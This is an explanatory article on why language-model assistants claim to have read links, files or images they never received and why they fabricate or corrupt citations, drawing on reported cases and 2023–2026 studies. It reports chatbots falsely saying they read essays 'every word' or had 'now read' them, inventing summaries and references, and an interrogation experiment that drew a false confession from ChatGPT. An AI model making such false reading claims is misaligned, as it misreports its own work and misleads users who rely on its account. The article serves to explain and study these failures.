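# Why language models claim to have read sources they could not open, and why they invent references

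## What a model receives when it is given a link, a file or a title

Assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes summarise web pages, files or papers whose text they never received. They also sometimes cite papers or court decisions that do not exist. Knowing what the model receives when a user supplies a link, a file or a title makes both failures easier to understand.

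A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the weights) until it predicts the next fragment of text well. These fragments, called tokens, average about four characters in English. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers requests, but it still writes its answers one token at a time.

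A model learns facts as it learns to predict text. A model that reliably completes a sentence about the boiling point of water has in some form stored the boiling point. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users of the company's Claude models, calls this stored knowledge "parametric memory" because it lies in the model's weights, also known as parameters. An answer can otherwise draw only on the context, which is all the text and images that the model receives for one reply.

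The context holds the conversation so far, any attached content and search results. It also holds material the user never sees, such as the product's standing instructions and notes saved from earlier conversations. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of its guide for developers, compares the context to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text used in training. Anthropic says its current flagship models can hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. A single article is therefore rarely too long to fit, and the usual problem is that it was never added to the context.

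When someone pastes a link, only the address enters the model's context, a string of perhaps eighty characters, even if the person has the page open in another browser tab. A language model has no network connection of its own, so other software has to fetch the page and add its text to the context.

The model starts that software with a tool call, a request to an outside program whose result enters the context. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes one such program, which a developer must first switch on. The model writes a short structured request containing the tool's name and the address. Anthropic's servers retrieve the page, extract the text if it is a PDF, and put the result into the context. The model then continues its reply. The tool accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, so it will not open one that the model has made up. It also cannot handle pages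 that a browser has to assemble by running JavaScript. Google's *URL context* describes a similar tool for the Gemini models. That tool looks first for a stored copy of the page and goes to the live site only if it finds none.

When a user gives only a title, a search tool must find an address before a fetch tool can retrieve the text.

### One request, four outcomes

Suppose a user pastes a link to an invented paper, "Harbour Noise and Homing Errors in Pigeons" (Orrell and Vance, 2019), and asks for a summary. The link's address contains the words of the title.

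In the simplest case, the model receives a result block in its context with the address, the time of retrieval and the full text of the paper, from the abstract to the reference list. It can report how many birds were released and what was measured, and it can truthfully say that it has read the paper. At most, the reply needs to mention that the copy could be out of date, since both Anthropic and Google warn that their tools may return a stored copy older than the live page. The model may still make mistakes in summarizing the text it received.

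A model often receives only part of the text. A search tool may return a title and a few sentences of the abstract. A newspaper or journal may send a headline, an opening paragraph and a prompt to subscribe, and a fetching program can record this as a success because it received a page. Tools also cut long documents. Anthropic lets developers cap the length of fetched content and uses 100,000 tokens in its example. It estimates a typical research PDF at about 125,000 tokens, so a paper of that length would lose its last fifth, which usually contains the discussion and limitations. Anthropic lists the address, content and retrieval time as the fields of a fetch result. It lists no field that marks a cut, so the only evidence of one is text that breaks off mid-sentence or has no conclusion.

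When only a paper's abstract is available, an accurate reply makes that clear. It might explain that the abstract describes slower returns among pigeons released near a working port, but that the methods and figures are missing. A reply that presents the abstract as "the paper" will look sound to anyone who checks it against the abstract, but it lets the user assume that the model has assessed the methods too.

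Asking the model how much it received is a weak check. *Key Findings for Gemini’s URL Context Tool, Gemini-interpreted*, by a developer who publishes as rhyannonjoy, describes a test from March 2026 in which gemini-2.5-flash fetched the same page three times and described what it had received. Google's count of the material stayed between 3,141 and 3,151 tokens, while the model estimated its length at 10,950, 17,476 and 15,221 characters. The test was small, and Google has since deprecated that generation of models, but it shows that a model can have a text in its context and still misjudge its length.

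When a fetch fails, the model receives an error instead of the document. Anthropic's tool returns a short code such as `url_not_accessible`, `unsupported_content_type` or `too_many_requests`. Google attaches a retrieval status to each address. In rhyannonjoy's test, a failed PDF fetch produced about 150 tokens, compared with about 3,100 for the successful page. This is the clearest case of a missing source because the context contains an explicit record of the failure. An accurate reply reports the failure and includes a request for the user to paste the text or attach the file. It can also list possible causes, labelled as guesses if the code does not give one.

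Models sometimes answer this way. In *Error from testing URL Context Tool*, a post on Google's forum, a developer with the username sseo described asking Gemini for the release time and a summary of a Reuters article. The tool returned an error status, and Gemini replied that it "was unable to access the content of the provided URL" and mentioned paywalls and login requirements as possible reasons.

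In the remaining case, the model receives nothing back, either because the product has no fetching tool or because the model answers without calling it. The context then contains the request and the address, but no document or error. The model has to infer from their absence that the page was not opened, while the address still contains the words "harbour", "noise", "homing" and "pigeons". An accurate reply would state that the model has only the link and has not seen the page.

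ChatGPT had no access to the web in its first months. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT couldn't access the internet*, tested it with four addresses he had made up, each for a supposed Ars Technica article about Taylor Swift. It refused two as fictional and a third because the date in the address seemed to be in the future. For the fourth, which had a plausible subject and a date in 2021, it wrote a summary that included a tweet and a teachers' conference. None of the three refusals gave the true reason, which was that ChatGPT could not open any link. When Willison pasted a link to a Google document that anyone could view, ChatGPT asked him for a "publicly accessible link" instead.

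The newer GPT-4 sometimes did better. When Willison asked it to list the processors on a Microsoft web page, it answered that it could not access websites, that its knowledge ended in September 2021, and that as far as it knew Windows 11 supported several generations of Intel chips. It then advised him to visit the page. But when he gave it the Taylor Swift web address, it invented an opinion piece. Willison could find no pattern in when it admitted that it could not open a page and when it made up the contents.

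ChatGPT has since gained the ability to browse, as Willison noted in an update of August 2024, but it could still invent a summary of a page it was unable to open. In *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, Willison (2024) reports that Patel, the editor of The Verge, gave ChatGPT a link to a piece he had written. The Verge's robots.txt, a file that specifies what automated visitors may fetch, barred ChatGPT's browser, and ChatGPT replied with an invented summary. Willison does not report whether the model had received an error or nothing at all, and a user could not tell from the reply.

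### Uploaded files

Software also has to turn an uploaded file into text or images before the model receives anything. The icon that appears in the chat confirms only that the upload worked. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* warns that users may be able to attach or preview a recording even when ChatGPT can't transcribe it.

Uploads of scanned documents may fail without warning. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, Claude processes the text and visual content of PDFs up to 100 pages, but only the text of PDFs between 101 and 1,000 pages. A scan is a series of images, so a 300-page scan has no text to extract unless someone has run character recognition on it. Without that text, the model would presumably receive little or nothing beyond the file name. If the name is "harbour-noise-pigeons.pdf", the model is in the same position as if it had received only a link.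 The accurate reply is that the file arrived without readable text.

A model may also receive only part of a long file. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, an undated help page for the business version, if a single document exceeds 110,000 tokens, only its first 110,000 enter the context directly. The rest goes into a private search index, from which ChatGPT retrieves passages that seem relevant to the question. This works for finding a particular clause in a contract, but OpenAI cautions that it can work poorly for summarizing very large documents.

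Documents uploaded together share the same allowance. ChatGPT Enterprise first divides 55,000 tokens evenly among them, then distributes another 55,000 in proportion to what remains of each. If a user uploaded a 40,000-token report with a 150,000-token one, the model would not directly receive about 7,400 tokens of the shorter report, although that report would have fitted whole on its own.

### Four kinds of failure

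People often use "hallucination" for everything that can go wrong here, which includes at least four different failures. The pigeon paper can illustrate them.

| Failure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False reading claim | A statement or clear implication that the model has read a source whose text was not in its context | The fetch returns an error, and the reply begins "In this paper, Orrell and Vance show..." |
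| Fabricated reference | A citation to a work or court decision that does not exist | The reply cites the pigeon paper, with journal and page numbers, though nobody ever wrote it |
| Corrupted reference | A citation to a real work with wrong details | The paper exists, but the reply dates it 2016 and names the wrong journal |
| Unsupported citation | A citation to a real source that does not say what the reply attributes to it | The reply cites the paper correctly as proof that noise shortens pigeons' lives, which its authors never studied |

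The definition of a false reading claim does not depend on intent. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, Willison (2023) agrees that the models have no intentions but still defends the word "lie" as the clearest warning to the public.

Searching library catalogues exposes a fabricated reference, and comparing a reference's details with the catalogue entry exposes a corrupted one. Catching an unsupported citation requires reading the source. Catching a false claim to have read a source requires the record of what entered the model's context, which users of chat products seldom have.

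The last three failures also occur at very different rates. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, separate them in much the same way. They put medical questions to three chatbots with web search in July 2026 and collected 720 responses. Of the 7,676 citations they matched to a real study, 232 (3.0 per cent) had wrong details. Another 23 citations, all from Claude, led to no real publication. The researchers did not measure how often the chatbots misattributed a finding to a correctly identified study.

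Telling a corrupted reference from a fabricated one takes judgement. *CiteCheck* (2026), which presents a method for detecting false references, classes a corruption as minor if the underlying paper is still recognisable and major if the result is a plausible reference to a work that does not exist. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes an intermediate case, "title drift", in which the model produces a near-paraphrase of a real title that is too different to match any record. "Port Noise and Navigation Failure in Homing Pigeons" would be an example if the Orrell and Vance paper existed. A strict matching rule counts such a reference as fabricated, although a person searching carefully might find the original.

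The words also have different meanings in different published counts. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that Ansari (2026) examined 100 "fabricated" citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Ansari classed 66 as total fabrications and 27 as partial corruption of details, so the label "fabricated" covered cases that a narrower definition might exclude.

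### Remembering a work and reading it

A model can summarise a source correctly without having received it. If "Harbour Noise and Homing Errors in Pigeons" were a well-known paper, its text, or many articles about it, might have been in the training data. The model could then state the main finding correctly from its weights even if the fetch tool returned an error. This is more likely for famous works. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a study by Niimi (2025), who found that the accuracy of references rises with the logarithm of a work's citation count. This suggests that models memorise what appears often in their training data.

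A correct summary is therefore poor evidence that the model opened the link. If the summary came from memory, the claim to have read the page is false even when the summary is correct. The link may lead to a revised version or a retraction notice, and the model's weights contain nothing published after training ended. A model working from memory can also mix a paper's contents with those of similar papers. A user who believes the model has just read the page has less reason to check for these problems.

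The accurate reply can still use what the model recalls, as long as it doesn't present this as something read from the link. It would state that the link did not open, that the model recalls a 2019 paper with this title reporting slower returns near a port, and that the details need checking against the page. GPT-4's answer about the Windows processors in 2023 took this form.

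## How a model summarises a document it has not read

A model that has only a link can still write a convincing summary, because the request contains a lot of information about the document. The address often contains the words of the title, and the website's name indicates the kind of text and its usual style. A file name may add a date, and an author's name suggests a field. Users supply more when they describe what they have sent, as in "my essay about leaving the church".

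The model builds its summary from these cues, one likely token at a time. Suppose it has only the address of the invented pigeon paper. Summaries of scientific papers usually open with the research question, and the address suggests that the question is whether harbour noise makes pigeons lose their way. Next comes the method. Researchers who study homing often release birds away from the loft and time their return, so the most likely text describes such releases and gives a believable number of birds. Since the title mentions "errors", the most likely reported result is that birds released near the harbour strayed or came back late. Summaries often end with a limitation, and a small sample is a plausible one for almost any animal study.

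Each sentence the model writes becomes part of the context for the next one. If the second sentence mentions 48 birds, the fourth will probably not mention 60, so the summary comes out consistent. Much of it may be correct, because titles usually describe their papers. But the address gives no basis for the number of birds, the size of the effect or any result that a reader would not expect from the title.

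In 2023, Willison tested ChatGPT with made-up web addresses. It refused to summarise one address but summarised another that differed only in its year, which shows how much a single cue can matter. The summary mentioned Taylor Swift's support for the 2017 March for Science and her criticism of politicians who deny climate change. Neither was in the address, but both are typical of an article about a celebrity and science. Given the same address, GPT-4 invented an opinion piece supposedly by Swift herself, which mentioned pandemics and artificial intelligence. The two models would at least have agreed on the author if they had read a real page.

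The website's name influences the style of the summary. Willison suggested giving ChatGPT two made-up web addresses for articles about Nickelback fans demanding refunds, one at the *New York Times* and one at the satirical site The Onion, and comparing the results. Although he had used ChatGPT since its launch, he wrote that he still nearly believed it could open links.

A model can also use the same cues to reply honestly. When Willison gave the Swift address to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, it searched for the words in the address and replied that the article was not available. It then summarised what other sources had reported about Swift and science education.

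### Amanda Guinzburg's exchange with ChatGPT

The best-known example of a model falsely claiming throughout a conversation to have read something dates from June 2025. In *Diabolus Ex Machina*, Guinzburg (2025) published what she describes as "unedited screenshots" of a conversation with ChatGPT. She was preparing a query letter, a writer's pitch to a literary agent, and wanted help choosing which of her essays to link.

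ChatGPT recommended essays and gave reasons for its choices. One reply puzzled Guinzburg, who asked whether it was really reading them. According to the science writer Brian Clegg (2025), who recounts the exchange on his blog, ChatGPT answered that it was reading "every word". When Guinzburg pointed out quotations that did not appear in her essay, ChatGPT replied that it had "messed up" and had made assumptions about the piece because it could not get the full text. After another summary unrelated to her work, it wrote: "I didn't read the piece and I pretended I had."

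The evidence for all this is Guinzburg's own screenshots. Clegg notes that he does not know her and cannot check them. The screenshots also do not show what entered the model's context, so we cannot tell whether ChatGPT received an error, part of a page or nothing. The invented quotations are the strongest evidence, because Guinzburg knows what she wrote and others could check the quotations against her essays online.

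Another writer tried the same thing after reading about an exchange that was probably Guinzburg's. He gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, a link to his essay "Overdrawn at the Memory Bank", which has the same title as a 1984 television film. ChatGPT replied that it had retrieved the article, then summarised it as a discussion of the film, which the essay never mentions. *When The Oracle Lies*, an undated essay on Substack, quotes the conversation at length.

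The writer objected, and asked whether ChatGPT had read the piece or guessed from the title and their past conversations. ChatGPT apologised for relying on the title. It then wrote "I've now read your real piece" and produced a second summary, about grief and the loss of the writer's brother, though he has never had a brother.

The correction had ruled out the film, but ChatGPT still had the words "overdrawn" and "memory" to work from, along with the conventions of the personal essay, in which grief is a common subject. When the writer pasted in the full text, ChatGPT correctly described it as an essay about the emptiness of creating apps with AI, so it could summarise the essay once it had the words. The writer's explanation for the earlier failure is that his link led to an intermediate page that hid the article.

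### Why the claim survives follow-up questions

When Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was reading her essays, the conversation already contained its recommendations and its reasons for them. In the text that models learn from, people who have just discussed an essay in detail usually say yes when asked whether they have read it. This makes "yes" a likely answer whether or not the model received the essays.

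When a user asks whether the model opened an essay, the model generates its answer from the text in its context. It doesn't look up what was opened, though OpenAI's servers presumably keep some record of the pages that ChatGPT's software fetches. An error message in the context, or the absence of any essay, could lead the model to the correct answer. But the context also contains several confident paragraphs about the essay's contents, which suggest that the model did read it, and the ordinary process of writing a reply doesn't force the model to check.

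In March 2023, Willison warned in *Misconceptions about large language models*, a series of posts, against trusting what a model writes about itself. His example was the false idea that Google had trained Bard, its chatbot at the time, on Gmail. The same warning applies when a user asks a model what it has read, because the answer is also a claim about the model's own history.

An apology does not solve the problem either, because the user still wants an assessment and the document is still missing. In ordinary correspondence, people who apologise for not reading a text often go on to say that they have now read it and give a better answer. ChatGPT's second reply about "Overdrawn at the Memory Bank" followed this pattern closely, although the link had produced nothing usable the first time and the writer's complaint added no text from the essay.

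This account is based on how language models work in general. Nobody has published the contexts behind these two conversations. The account also does not explain why a model sometimes admits immediately that it cannot open a link.

### Why a confession proves little

A model's admission that it did not read a document comes from the same process as its summary. In *When The Oracle Lies*, the writer asked ChatGPT whether it had assumed the essay's contents from the title, and ChatGPT repeated that explanation in its apology. The explanation was probably right, but in the same reply ChatGPT falsely claimed that it had now read the essay.

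Near the end of Guinzburg's conversation, ChatGPT called itself "careless and dishonest". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues in his June 2025 essay *LLMs* that it was neither and was only putting words together in context. However, he thinks ChatGPT probably had not read the links. He expected newer models that could open links, such as OpenAI's o3, to do better in such a conversation, but not to stop inventing things.

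A model's admission is useful evidence only if the model is less likely to make it when it is false. An experiment by Paul Heaton, who directs criminal justice research at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, gives reason to doubt that this condition holds. The American news site The Intercept (2026) reports that Heaton tried to make ChatGPT confess to hacking his email and texting his contacts, neither of which it was able to do.

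He used the Reid technique, a confrontational method of interrogation common in American police departments. He began by accusing ChatGPT of the hacking, which it denied. It kept denying it when he said that things would go better if it confessed. Then he lied, as American police may legally do to suspects. He claimed that a real OpenAI employee, whom he named, had told him of a software flaw that allowed the hacking. ChatGPT's replies became less certain. It still described the hacking as impossible, but added that it could not disprove his claim.

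Heaton finally drafted a confession and adjusted the wording until ChatGPT endorsed it. The confession attributed the finding to an OpenAI investigation that Heaton had made up, and included the words "I accept this conclusion" and an offer to help prevent a recurrence.

Saul Kassin, a psychologist who studies false confessions, told The Intercept that the result was striking because ChatGPT does not suffer the stress and fatigue that make people confess. But a false premise in the context may be enough to make a language model confess. ChatGPT had no way to check the claim about the employee, and the statement it endorsed follows reasonably from that claim. The wording is also weaker than a direct confession, since ChatGPT accepted someone else's supposed finding and did not describe carrying out the act.

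The experiment was a single conversation, and The Intercept reports it from Heaton's account without naming the version of ChatGPT. The reporter discloses that he is a journalism fellow at Heaton's centre, and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over its use of copyrighted articles. Heaton had to press much harder than Guinzburg did. His result shows that ChatGPT could endorse a false admission, but not how readily it would deny having read a document it had received.

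Controlling what the model receives gives better evidence than questioning it. Willison proposed a simple way to do this in 2023. The tester adds words to a web address that the model seems to have read, confirms that the new address leads nowhere, and asks the model to summarise the page. If the model produces a summary, this proves that it will invent one, but not that it invented the summary of the original page.

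### Tests with missing images

Researchers have run large controlled tests of this kind with images, in which they ask a model that accepts both pictures and text about a picture without attaching one. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called Phantom-0, made up of such questions about 20 categories of medical, scientific, technical and everyday images. The researchers counted a "mirage" whenever a model described visual details without expressing uncertainty or mentioning that the image was missing.

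The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from the second half of 2025. On average, they confidently described the absent images more than 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers added the kind of instructions testers commonly use with image questions, the rate for most models rose to between 90 and 100 per cent. The descriptions included car number plates, expiry dates and brain nodules.

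Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, repeating each request 200 times. "Normal" and replies that gave no diagnosis were among the most frequent answers, but diseases together outnumbered them. Heart attacks and skin cancer were among the most common diagnoses. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore be diagnosed with melanoma.

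A model can answer questions about an image correctly without seeing it. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six widely used tests of image understanding, and the four models they tested kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray test. On new questions from the same test, it outscored the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Because it could not process X-rays, its success depended on patterns in the wording of the questions.

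GPT-5.1 also scored higher when the question implied that an image was there than when the researchers told it there was no image and asked it to guess. "Summarise this paper" similarly implies that the paper is there.

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found comparable rates in a separate study of 14 models. On 19,004 examples from ten subject areas, 57.3 to 75.0 per cent of answers were mirages, depending on the model. They also built a detector that uses a separate program to compare the question with the image before releasing an answer. The detector alone reduced the rate to 7.5 per cent.

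A model might not use an image it is given. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image, and tests whether the model's internal activity reveals which answers probably did not depend on the image.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to training. A model in training sees an image V and a question Q, and incurs a penalty that grows as the probability it gives to the correct answer A falls. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best model that ignores every image has an average penalty higher than the best possible model by exactly

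I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given both the question and the image. The difference between them is the information the image adds. If most answers can be inferred from the question alone, this difference is small, and training does little to distinguish a model that uses the image from one that does not. In the ten subject areas that Ahmed and colleagues used, at least one of five commercial models answered 46.1 per cent of the questions correctly without the image.

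Their other point concerns what training leaves out. The training examples always come with a valid image, so the penalty never depends on how the model responds when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that its training makes likely for the question q. Its answer a then comes close to the one that it would give for the single likeliest image, v*:

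p(a | q, no image) ≈ p(a | q, v*).

The averaging is an assumption, but it would explain the bias towards disease, because people tend to publish and collect medical images that show something wrong. The same explanation fits the pigeon summary fairly well, with a document in place of the image. The summary is roughly what a model would write about the most likely paper with that title. The parallel is limited because Ahmed and colleagues tested only images, and developers may already train assistants on some requests with missing documents.

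If missing examples are the cause, adding them should help. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models, some of them more than once, on questions paired with the right image, a blank one or a wrong one, and instructed them to decline when the image was blank or wrong. Before this training, the models gave mirage answers to between 45.0 and 88.2 per cent of the test questions with blank or wrong images, and afterwards to between 2.9 and 18.1 per cent. None of the remaining mirage answers involved blank images, and most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the right type, such as another patient's X-ray.

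The training also made models decline some questions they should have answered. Across four training runs, one model wrongly rejected between 3.5 and 25.0 per cent of valid images. The improvement depended on the examples with blank and wrong images, and general training in refusal did not produce it.

### When the context holds only a citation

A citation can also affect an answer without supplying any of the source's text. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) tested how citations affect what models write about factual claims. They took 110,282 true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and attached either a real or a fabricated citation. This produced 220,564 prompts across four combinations of claim and citation type. They also tested each claim without a citation for comparison.

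One study tested seven models and used another model to judge whether each answer contained a hallucination. Without citations, the judge found hallucinations in 12 to 31 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Adding a citation of either kind raised the rate in all seven models, averaged over true and false claims.

The results differed for true and false claims, which the average does not show. The table shows how the hallucination rate changed after Khurana and colleagues added a fabricated citation.

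| Model | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | up 22.3 points | down 13.9 points |
| GPT 5.4 mini | up 19.6 points | down |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | up 15.0 points | down 6.5 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | up 10.2 points | up |
| Phi-4 Mini | up 3.8 points | up |
| Gemma 3 4B | up 3.7 points | up |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | up 3.2 points | almost no change |

Among the models whose rate rose on false claims, the largest rise was 4.6 points. Khurana and colleagues describe true claims with fabricated citations as the worst condition for every model, but by their own figures, two models did worse on false claims with no citation. Gemma 3 4B's rate was 24.1 per cent on true claims with fabricated citations and 42.2 per cent on false claims with no citation. DeepSeek's rates were 16.3 and 19.4 per cent.

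An invented article had about the same effect whether it was attributed to *Nature* or to an obscure journal. The wording of the citation mattered more. Openings such as "According to" were among the two riskiest formats for five of the seven models, while giving only an author's name and a year was the safest for six. Legal claims were the least affected. The highest rates, above 77 per cent for Llama and Claude, came from true general-knowledge claims with fabricated citations. The "real" citations for general knowledge are a poor comparison, because Khurana and colleagues took them from publications in the other three fields.

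Khurana and colleagues suggest that a citation makes Llama, Claude and GPT scrutinise false claims more closely. A simpler tendency would also explain both columns for these models: a doubtful citation may make them more likely to reject the claim it accompanies, true or false, so that they make more mistakes about true claims and fewer about false ones. We cannot tell from the published rates which explanation is right, because the judge gave only a yes or no for each answer. A reply could count as a hallucination either for denying a true claim or for accepting it but inventing details about the cited study.

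## How a model composes a false reference, and how often

A model writes a reference one token at a time, the same way it writes a summary. Suppose a user asks for a paper about harbour noise and pigeons, and the model has no search tool. Many reference styles put the authors first, so the model has to write surnames before the title. The most likely surnames are those that often appear in text about pigeon homing. The title then has to fit the request and the authors, the journal has to fit the title, and the year has to fit all of these. The last field is often an identifier such as a DOI, a permanent code for a single article.

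Write r for the request, and A, T, V, Y and I for the authors, title, venue, year and identifier. The model's probability of writing a particular reference is then

P(A, T, V, Y, I | r) = P(A | r) × P(T | r, A) × P(V | r, A, T) × P(Y | r, A, T, V) × P(I | r, A, T, V, Y).

Each factor is the probability of one field given the request and the fields before it. If the model has memorised a real paper, the correct journal and year become very likely once the authors and title are written. If it hasn't, some journals are still more likely than others, and the model writes a plausible one. The formula has no term for whether any work combines these five values.

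Models learn the form of a reference much better than the facts, because the training data contains far more examples of the form. Every reference list puts initials with surnames and the volume before the pages, but an article's page numbers appear only where somebody has cited it in full. The same difference exists within a DOI, whose opening digits usually identify the publisher and recur in thousands of references, while the rest belongs to a single article.

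False references often contain real parts. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on a marketing method called RFM analysis. The model returned "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", listed as a 2010 article by four authors, with a journal, volume and page numbers. The article does not exist, but Niimi found two of the surnames on one real study, the start of the title on another, and the journal's name elsewhere.

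Invented references imitate real ones well, but not perfectly. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, trained a program to tell verified references from unverified ones by their text alone. Given one of each, the best version would rate the unverified one more suspicious about 88 per cent of the time. Unverified references listed slightly fewer authors on average, and 5 per cent of them used "et al.", compared with 22 per cent of verified ones.

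A reference is wrong if any one of its fields is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each reference has five fields and that a model gets each field right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The model would then get all five fields right in only about 59 per cent of its references (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

Errors tend to occur together, so this calculation underestimates how many references are fully correct at a given field accuracy. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, three models with web search wrote bibliographic entries for 931 real papers, given only the title and first author or authors. They got 83.6 per cent of the fields right. With about eight checkable fields per entry, about 24 per cent of entries would be fully correct if errors were independent, but the actual figure was 50.9 per cent. When the author or year was wrong, the venue and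 DOI were usually wrong too, as one would expect if the model had described a different paper.

### Why models recall famous papers better

Niimi's main experiment tested which references a model can reproduce from its weights. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without a search tool, to suggest five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics, then checked all 100 references by hand in Google Scholar. Fifteen were correct in every bibliographic detail, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper.

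For 81 of the references that matched a real paper, Niimi compared the generated text with the true record, using a similarity score that approaches 1 as the two converge. The score rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count c:

similarity ≈ 0.129 + 0.088 ln c.

Each doubling of the citation count therefore adds about 0.06, whether from 50 to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000. Citation counts explained 56 per cent of the variation. Niimi treats them as a stand-in for how often a paper's details appear in the training data, which OpenAI does not publish.

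Niimi also identifies two thresholds. At about 90 citations, GPT-4.1 begins to shift from composing references to recalling them. From 1,248 citations, according to Niimi, it reproduces them almost word for word. The second threshold is weaker than it sounds, because it is just the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect results. Niimi's own examples of errors include papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. For the paper with 12,218, GPT-4.1 gave the correct title and first author but the wrong journal, year and final author.

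The most-cited of the three shows how fame can cause an error. Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 gave the right authors and the later article's journal, but gave the title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" and the year as 2023. Niimi calls this "memory interference", in which the model merges well-known records that resemble each other.

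Among the 68 partly wrong references, the title and first author were steadily more accurate the more citations a paper had. Co-authors and journals were mostly wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. This fits the explanation from training data, since people discussing a paper usually mention its title and first author but seldom its page numbers.

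Niimi found no relationship between a paper's citation count and whether GPT-4.1 gave the correct year, and concludes that the model estimates the year from when a topic was popular. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, since it asked for "recent" papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. In all four errors that Niimi prints beside the true record, GPT-4.1 gave the year as 2023. The comparison of citation counts and years also left out the fifteen fully correct references, whose years were right. In the BibTeX study, where the models could search, the year was one of the more accurate fields, at 88.3 per cent.

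### When a familiar name prevents a refusal

Imperfect memory does not explain why a model offers a reference instead of saying that it doesn't know one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, may provide part of the explanation. It examines the internal activity of the company's small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, looking for "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and "circuits", chains of features that affect one another.

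One of these circuits helps determine whether the model answers a factual question or says it doesn't know. A blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes it as a default refusal, which treats the subject as unfamiliar and steers the model towards declining unless something intervenes. A name such as "Michael Jordan" activates features for known entities, which suppress the refusal, so the model answers.

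This works well when the model knows both the name and the answer. The review's example of how it can fail is a request for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. His name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even if the model cannot recall any particular paper he wrote. The model then writes the most likely title, which may belong to someone else's paper or to no paper at all. A request for a paper by an unknown researcher would be safer, because the unfamiliar name would leave the refusal in place.

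The finding comes from Anthropic's own study of one small model, and it concerns questions about a named person or thing. Many users, and most researchers who test models, ask for papers on a topic instead, and those requests may contain no name for the circuit to respond to. A familiar topic might have the same effect as a name, but that is a guess.

### Asking the model about its own references

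Anthropic says one reason to study a model's internal activity is that talking to the model can reveal only so much. An earlier experiment, however, got useful evidence from conversation alone. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had models produce references, then asked them about those references, including who the authors were. They checked whether the answers were consistent, without consulting any outside source.

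The models, including GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, often gave inconsistent lists of authors for invented references, but they often recalled the authors accurately for real ones. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can in this sense "know" when it is inventing a reference. The formula for composing a reference suggests why. If the model has memorised a paper, one list of authors is much more likely than any other. Many different lists could plausibly fit an invented title, and because the model chooses partly at random, its answer changes.

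Two larger studies from 2026 found the same pattern in repeated requests. Naser asked each model the same question three times. References that appeared in only one of the three replies matched a real publication 28.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent for those that appeared in at least two. Agreement between models was an even better sign that a reference was real. Only 16.5 per cent of titles offered by a single model were real, compared with 95.6 per cent of those offered by three or more.

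In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) repeated requests to language models and measured how often the same titles recurred, on a scale from 0 (never) to almost 1. Real titles recurred more than false ones in all thirteen models. For DeepSeek, real titles averaged 0.58 and false ones 0.23.

Asking a model directly whether a reference is real works much worse. Xu and colleagues gave the same thirteen models 100 references from published papers, half of them false. The models judged 38 per cent correctly on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Baidu's ERNIE did best, with 56 per cent, but only because it called 94 of the 100 references false. On average, the models rejected 70 per cent of the genuine references. The false ones may have been unusually convincing, since they had already got past peer reviewers, but that could explain only the models' failure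 to spot them.

Consistency is only indirect evidence that a reference exists. A model may give different details each time for a real but obscure paper, and it may give the same false reference every time if the training data contained it.

### Two audits from 2026

Naser tested ten models from six developers. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were all smaller, cheaper versions, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser asked for references in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedical research, and language technology and AI. A program searched three large publication databases for each of the 69,557 references the models produced.

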